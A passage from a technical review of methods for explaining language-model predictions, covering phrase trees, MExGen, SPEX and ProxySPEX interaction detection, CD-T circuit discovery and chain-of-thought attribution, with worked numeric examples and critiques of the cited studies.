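- One raises acceptance to 90% for all predictions. People then accept 72 right predictions and 18 wrong ones.
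- The other raises acceptance to 90% for right predictions and lowers it to 40% for wrong ones. People then accept 72 right predictions and 8 wrong ones.

A study that showed only correct predictions could not tell these explanations apart. Singh and colleagues used only predictions that the model had got right, and their survey told the students that all the results came from "the good model". Jin and colleagues also explained only correct predictions on TACRED. Trusting the predictions was therefore always justified, and an explanation could do well by looking sensible.

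Edin and colleagues cite an experiment in which incorrect explanations persuaded doctors of a wrong diagnosis. A tree of sensible phrases could mislead people in the same way, especially if a parser chose the phrases, because they would look just as sensible for a bad model.

A larger study also shows that people's impressions and automatic tests can disagree. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced MExGen, which scores an input's sentences and then smaller parts of some of them. They surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company about explanations of news summaries. The multi-level scores were preferred by 56.2% and sentence scores alone by 43.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

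The participants also compared scores based on the summariser's probabilities with scores based on how much the wording of its summary changed. More of them thought the wording-based scores better explained how the summariser had generated the summary, by 54.5% to 35.2% in one comparison and 60.2% to 34.1% in another. The automatic tests had not shown this advantage. The participants could not observe how the summariser worked, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measures perception and not necessarily faithfulness.

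### How to test the tree

A test of the tree itself would keep the scoring method fixed and change only the groups. One could score the same predictions with SOC and show people the scores in four ways: as single words, in the tree an algorithm built, in a parser's tree, and in a random tree with the same number of groups of each size. A fifth condition would show no explanation.

The test of faithfulness would use each display to predict how an edit changes the model's output. In the invented model for "not bad fun", the single words "not", "bad" and "fun" have logits of −0.4, −1.7 and 1.4. Going by these alone, deleting "not" should raise the output by 0.4. A tree that also shows 1.1 for "not bad" suggests a fall of 2.8, from 1.1 to −1.7. The output falls by 2.5, so the tree's prediction is nearly right and the prediction from the word scores has the wrong sign. Over many longer texts,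 comparison with the random trees would show how much of such an advantage comes from choosing the right groups. The edits should leave natural sentences, so that the test doesn't depend on how the model handles padding.

In the test with people, participants would see one of the five displays, predict the model's output for an edited sentence, and decide whether to accept the original prediction, which would be wrong half the time. Researchers would count correct answers and would not ask about trust. Reliably detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% would require about 350 independent answers per condition, roughly ten times as many as each method received in the ACD study. If people did as well with random trees as with the algorithm's tree, the benefit would come from seeing scores for some phrases, and the algorithm's choice of groups would not help.

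## Do the methods carry over to large language models?

The classifiers in the previous sections read at most a few hundred words and returned one label, and researchers could run them thousands of times with little computing power. A large language model may read a prompt of many pages and write several paragraphs in reply. Many companies sell such models only as a service that returns text, without gradients or internal states.

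HEDGE needs changes before it can score a phrase in a large language model, because its score is a margin between classes and a written reply has no competing class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists two choices that researchers now have to make: which output to explain, such as the probability of one token (a word or word fragment) or the correctness of the whole answer, and which pieces of the input to score. According to the same paper, hierarchical methods extend cleanly to large language models, but researchers have to set the level of detail in advance.

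### Turning a reply into a number

MExGen, the method that Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested in their user study, starts with a "scalarizer", a function that turns text into a number. If the model reveals its probabilities, the number is the average log probability of the original reply when the model reads an altered input *x*:

S(*x*) = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(token *t* of the reply, given the earlier tokens and *x*),

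where ℓ is the number of tokens in the reply. If this average is −0.5 for a full article and −1.3 without its third sentence, the sentence has an occlusion score of 0.8. For a reply of one token, S is the log probability of a class, so classification is a special case.

If the service returns only text, the model must generate a new reply for each altered input, and the scalarizer measures how similar the new reply is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several similarity measures. For one summarisation model, BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by their vectors, ranked the input's parts in the order closest to the ranking from log probabilities.

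A single number for a long reply can hide what changed. If removing a sentence lowers the log probability of one name by 5 and leaves the other 49 tokens unchanged, the average falls by only 0.1. It would fall by the same amount if every token's log probability dropped by 0.1, but a reader would care much more about the change to the name.

### From sentences to phrases

MExGen keeps the number of model calls down by scoring large pieces of text first:

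1. Split the input into sentences and score each one.
2. Pick the few sentences with the highest scores.
3. Split these into phrases or words and leave the others whole.
4. Score all the pieces again.

In the summarisation experiments, MExGen used a parser to split up to three sentences into phrases of at most 10 words. In question answering, it split one sentence into words.

The scores can come from leave-one-out, from a version of the Shapley value limited to neighbouring pieces, or from C-LIME, a form of LIME that needs fewer model calls. Ordinary LIME uses thousands of altered texts and may remove most of the input. C-LIME uses about ten altered texts per piece and removes at most three pieces at a time, so the texts stay close to the original. At ten calls per piece, an article of 30 sentences takes 300 calls in the first round. If three sentences then split into six phrases each, the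 second round has 45 pieces and takes 450 calls. Scoring 600 single words the same way would take 6,000.

To test the scores, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scored pieces first and measured how far the scalarizer's value fell. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for removals of up to 20% of the tokens. Higher is better, and figures are comparable only within a row. XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail are news summarisation datasets, and SQuAD is a question-answering dataset. PartitionSHAP is the SHAP library's partition explainer, which groups tokens without a parser.

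| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | Local Shapley | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

C-LIME beats PartitionSHAP in every row, but its lead is small for Flan-UL2, by far the largest of the three models at 20 billion parameters. Leave-one-out does worse than PartitionSHAP on that model. The methods differ in how they split the text and how they score the pieces, so the table doesn't show how much the parser's phrases helped. A comparison with LIME on the same pieces was possible only for DistilBart, where C-LIME also did better.

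MExGen goes from coarse to fine, as HEDGE does, but it doesn't measure interactions. If a prompt contains "not bad", MExGen can score the phrase or its two words, but it doesn't show how much of the phrase's effect comes from combining them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest adding hierarchical explanations in future work and name LS-Tree as a candidate.

### Finding interactions with random masks

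SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, looks for interactions between words. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Word-level methods score "never" and "fails" as favourable, while SPEX reports the pair as an interaction.

The method treats the model's output as a function of a mask, a list that says which pieces of the input are present. Six words have 64 possible masks. Any such function *f* is a sum with one coefficient F(T) for every set of words T:

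f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T),

where S is the set of words present and |S ∩ T| counts the words that S and T share. This is a Fourier transform for functions of yes-or-no inputs. To get F(T), one takes the average output over texts that keep an even number of the words in T, subtracts the average over texts that keep an odd number, and halves the result.

In the two-word model from the start of the report, the outputs are 0 for the empty text, −0.5 for "not", −2 for "bad" and +1.5 for "not bad". The pair's even average is 0.75 and its odd average is −1.25, so its coefficient is 1.0. The other coefficients are −0.75 for "not", 0 for "bad" and −0.25 for the empty set. The interaction of 4.0 is four times the pair's coefficient.

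A text of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients, so SPEX can work only if nearly all of them are close to zero. Kang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that they are. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that in several large language models a few interactions are strong and the vast majority are near zero, though it used only 20 inputs per model and dataset.

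SPEX searches for the large coefficients in three steps:

1. **Add them up in groups.** SPEX runs the model on a family of 256 masks. A short Fourier transform of the outputs gives 256 totals, each the sum of a different group of coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one of them.
2. **Identify the words.** SPEX then flips the same words in every mask of the family, so that present words become absent and absent words present. This reverses the sign of F(T) if an odd number of the flipped words are in T. Different flips produce a string of plus and minus signs that reveals which words T contains. The flips follow an error-correcting code from telecommunications, so SPEX can read the string even if noise has changed some signs.
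3. **Repeat.** SPEX uses three families of masks, combines their estimates, and tries again to read the groups it could not read before.

With Kang and colleagues' settings, SPEX makes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(*n*) model calls for *n* pieces of input, or roughly 38,000 for 1,000 words. That is a lot for one explanation, but it is far fewer than the number of three-word sets in such a text, about 166 million, and SPEX can also find larger sets.

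Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on the question-answering datasets HotpotQA and DROP. They used R² to measure how well the recovered coefficients predict the model's output for new random masks. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score each piece separately. On short inputs, it did about as well as methods that check every possible interaction up to a fixed size.

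A random mask removes about half of the text, so this R² mostly measures how well SPEX predicts the model's output on badly damaged inputs. SPEX could do this well and still be wrong about the effect of deleting one "not". C-LIME's altered texts are much closer to the original input. Kang and colleagues also ran a test closer to the edits a reader would try, removing the most influential pieces from the full input. SPEX again beat the single-piece methods on long texts.

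Some individual results are easy to interpret. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. In a modified trolley problem, where the trolley is heading away from five people, GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley", and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle. Replacing "trolley" with another vehicle would have tested this directly.

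### A different meaning of "hierarchical"

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of calls by using a further pattern, that interactions tend to be hierarchical. When a set of words has a large coefficient, its subsets tend to have large coefficients too. For example, if "never", "fails" and "impress" interact as a group, then "never" and "fails" probably also interact as a pair.

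A hierarchy as Butler and colleagues define it can include "never" with "fails", "fails" with "impress", and "never" with "impress", and the words need not be neighbours. This differs from a tree of phrases, where "fails" can join either "never" or "impress" first, but not both. The hierarchy also doesn't describe grammatical structure.

To measure the pattern, they take the *k* largest coefficients, each of which belongs to a set of words. For each set, they calculate the share of its subsets with one word fewer that are also on the list, and then they average the shares. For "not bad", the three largest coefficients belong to the pair, to "not" and to the empty set. The pair scores ½ because "not" is on the list but "bad" isn't. "Not" scores 1 because its only smaller subset, the empty set, is on the list. The empty set has no smaller subsets and counts as 1, so the average is (½ + 1 +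 1)/3, or 83%. On 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, the average was consistently above 80%. But the models were DistilBERT and CLIP, which matches images with text. Both are far smaller than a modern large language model, so this is only indirect evidence that interactions in large models follow the same pattern.

ProxySPEX replaces SPEX's coded masks with a simpler procedure:

1. Run the model on texts with random pieces masked.
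2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's output from the mask.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest, of which about 200 were enough in the experiments.
4. If it improves predictions, fit the values of those coefficients again to the model's outputs.

Gradient-boosted trees are a series of small decision trees (unrelated to phrase trees), each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A decision tree splits the data on one word at a time. For "not bad", it would split first on "not", because the average output is 0.5 with the word and −1 without it. "Bad" makes no difference on average, but after the first split it makes a large difference in both branches, so the tree finds the interaction. If neither word had an average effect, splitting on either one first would not improve the predictions, and the tree could miss the interaction. Butler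 and colleagues confirmed this weakness in simulations, where the trees did badly on large interactions whose subsets had no large effects.

On the film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's R² with about a tenth of the model calls. Total computing time fell less, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP. With a larger model, the calls take up more of the total time, so the time saving should be closer to tenfold.

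The main experiments used reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and image–caption pairs with 60 to 85 pieces. For an input with *n* pieces, the number of calls to the model was between 2 and 8 times *n* log₂(*n*), or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 calls for 100 sentences and 7,000 to 28,000 for 400 words. On average over the datasets, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of LASSO, a linear model with one score per piece. LASSO stopped improving as the number of calls grew, which suggests that single scores could not describe the remaining variation in the model's output. The question-answering results come from Llama models, which are listed as 8-billion-parameter versions in the paper's main text but as a 3-billion-parameter version in its appendix.

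Butler and colleagues also used 96 attention heads of a Llama model as the pieces, instead of words, and switched off random subsets of them. When they then removed heads selected with ProxySPEX, the model answered more history questions correctly than when they removed heads selected with LASSO.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) shortens the procedure further with ProxySHAP, which computes Shapley interactions directly from the boosted trees. ProxySPEX first converts the trees into Fourier coefficients and has to discard small coefficients to keep that conversion manageable.

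### Contextual decomposition for transformers

Murdoch and colleagues designed CD for LSTMs, and it had no rules for attention. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds them in a version called CD-T. As before, β is the part of a state that comes from the chosen source, and γ is the rest.

For each word, attention computes a query, a key and a value. The match between one word's query and another's key gives a score, the softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights mix the values. CD-T handles these steps as follows:

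- Divide queries, keys and values with the rule of Singh and colleagues for linear layers.
- Give β the product of the two β parts of query and key, and give γ the remainder of the score.
- Compute the weights twice, once from the β scores alone and once from the full scores. The first result is β, and the difference is γ.
- Multiply the β weights by the β values, and give γ whatever is missing from the true output.

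Jin and colleagues did not decompose the softmax when they applied SCD to BERT, so CD-T fills a gap. But softmax weights always add up to 1, so CD-T's rule gives β a full set of weights even if the source contributed nothing to the scores. Suppose two words have β scores of 0 and 0 and full scores of 3 and 0. The real weights are 0.95 and 0.05, but β gets 0.5 and 0.5. As in the original CD, the parts still add up to the correct totals, but how the rule divides each total is a convention.

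Hsu and colleagues use CD-T to find circuits, the small sets of internal components that produce a particular behaviour, rather than to score phrases. The source is now an attention head, and its β is the difference between the head's output on the current text and its average output on a set of comparison texts. CD-T carries this difference forward and measures how much of it reaches the model's answer. The algorithm keeps the heads with the most influence, then looks for earlier heads that influence those, and so on. It removes unnecessary heads and stops when the circuit performs about as well as the whole model or no longer improves.

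They tested it on three tasks for which other researchers had already worked out circuits by hand:

- Completing "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary" (GPT-2 small).
- Giving a later year after a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" (GPT-2 small).
- Predicting the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function (a four-layer model made for interpretability research).

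CD-T separated the heads in the hand-made circuits from the others with an average AUC of 97%, where 50% is chance. It took seconds, while ACDC, an established method that switches components off one after another, often took hours. EAP, a faster approximation, was about as quick as CD-T but slightly less accurate on the first two tasks.

The best circuits contained 0.4%, 5.5% and 31.3% of the model's components. In testing, they beat at least 80% of random circuits, including much larger ones, but Hsu and colleagues incorrectly describe this as being "80% more faithful" than random circuits. On the year task, one CD-T circuit answered correctly 98.1% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the whole model. On Python examples that the whole model always got right, a CD-T circuit was right only 57% of the time and the hand-made circuit 54%. The hand-made circuits beat CD-T circuits of the same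 size in a test of how well circuits reproduce the model's performance.

These results show that CD's division into two parts is useful inside transformers, at least small ones. They don't show whether CD-T would give good phrase scores. The phrase correlations of Jin and colleagues, where CD did poorly on BERT, would be an obvious test.

### Tracing an answer through the reasoning

Many models now write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The prompt may affect the answer mainly through these steps, and a method that measures only the prompt's direct effect will miss this indirect effect.

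*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses this with CAGE, which uses an existing method, such as occlusion or integrated gradients, to score how much each earlier sentence influenced each generated one. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. It then multiplies the influences along each path from the prompt to the answer and adds the products.

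Suppose a prompt has two sentences, A and B, and the model writes one reasoning step before its answer. The step depends 80% on A and 20% on B. The answer depends 70% on the step, 10% directly on A and 20% directly on B. B's direct influence on the answer is twice A's. When influence through the step is included, A's total is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66 and B's is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct scores from five underlying methods, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they deleted the highest-scored prompt sentences first, the probability of the original output fell faster with CAGE's rankings in all 80 comparisons in the main text. The average improvement was 16% on maths problems and 11% on the other two datasets.

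They also measured whether CAGE finds all the sentences that matter in a maths problem. It won 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. This second result is weaker evidence, partly because the irrelevant sentences in the test read "Unrelated sentence." In addition, a method does better on the measure if it spreads its scores evenly over the real sentences, which may not all matter equally.

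CAGE drops negative scores, which is a serious loss for a hierarchical explanation. If one sentence of a prompt makes a later step less likely, CAGE gives it no influence on that step, so the graph can't show a reversal. But Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the results much worse, because the signs flip and cancel as the influences multiply.

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) present AttriCoT, which removes one sentence or step at a time and measures the change in the average log probability of every later step, keeping the sign of the change. Each run gives the effects of one removal on all later steps, so about 50 runs produce the 1,180 scores for 10 prompt sentences and 40 generated steps. Across five datasets and four models, AttriCoT predicted the effect of removals better than Thought Anchors, an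 earlier method that masks sentences. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the improvement reached 15% to 30%, depending on the model.

By default, AttriCoT fits a linear model to single removals, which reproduces occlusion scores unless one adds a penalty. Like occlusion, it can therefore miss the importance of an intermediate result that the chain of thought states twice. A second version also removes random pairs of steps, but it still fits one number per step, so it cannot represent interactions between steps.

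Two other methods score whole sentences or paragraphs. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a separate model on prompts and replies to estimate which prompt sentences go with which reply sentences. This needs no further calls to the original model, but it learns from observed texts and doesn't test the effect of removing a sentence. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses the model's internal features to estimate how much each paragraph of its standing instructions contributes to a reply. In every case, a paragraph's share was higher when the question concerned that paragraph than when the question was neutral.

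### What became of the tree?

Newer methods keep different parts of the earlier ones. MExGen takes phrases from a parser and works from large pieces to small ones. SPEX and ProxySPEX look for interactions, including those between words that aren't adjacent, as Ju and colleagues did. CD-T divides the model's internal states. Occlusion is still widely used. But none of these methods puts a phrase's score next to the scores of its parts so that a reader can see what joining them changed.

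SOC's context sampling has also mostly disappeared. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had BERT fill in the removed words and saw no measurable benefit over leaving them out, although Jin and colleagues had found that sampling the words around a phrase helped.

The amount of computation explains only part of the change. With SOC's usual 40 runs per phrase, scoring a ready-made tree over 500 words would take about 40,000 runs, while SPEX needs about 34,000 for a text of that length. The bigger obstacle is probably that a tree with 999 nodes is too hard to read. A list of interactions isn't easy to read either, and both Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues name this as a limitation.

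A tree would be more practical for one sentence than for a whole prompt. MExGen could find the sentence that matters most, and LS-Tree could then score its phrases while the rest of the prompt stays unchanged. For a 20-word sentence, that would add about 40 calls to the several hundred that MExGen already makes.

Phrase scores are still needed for large language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares word-level methods on sentiment predictions by Llama. In one negative review, several methods picked out isolated words such as "positive" and missed the phrase that explained the prediction. This is a single example, but Murdoch and colleagues described the same failure for LSTMs.

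Tests of phrase-level explanations are also underdeveloped. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares explanations made of interacting phrases with explanations made of single words, but it flattens the phrases into lists of words before scoring them. In its experiments with BERT and BART, no method was best on every property.

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, argue that an interpretation method should be shown to work on at least dozens of varied tasks, as early prediction methods had to be. They say SPEX and CD-T are among the methods that struggle to meet some of the paper's standards. Yu helped develop both, as well as the original CD and ACD.
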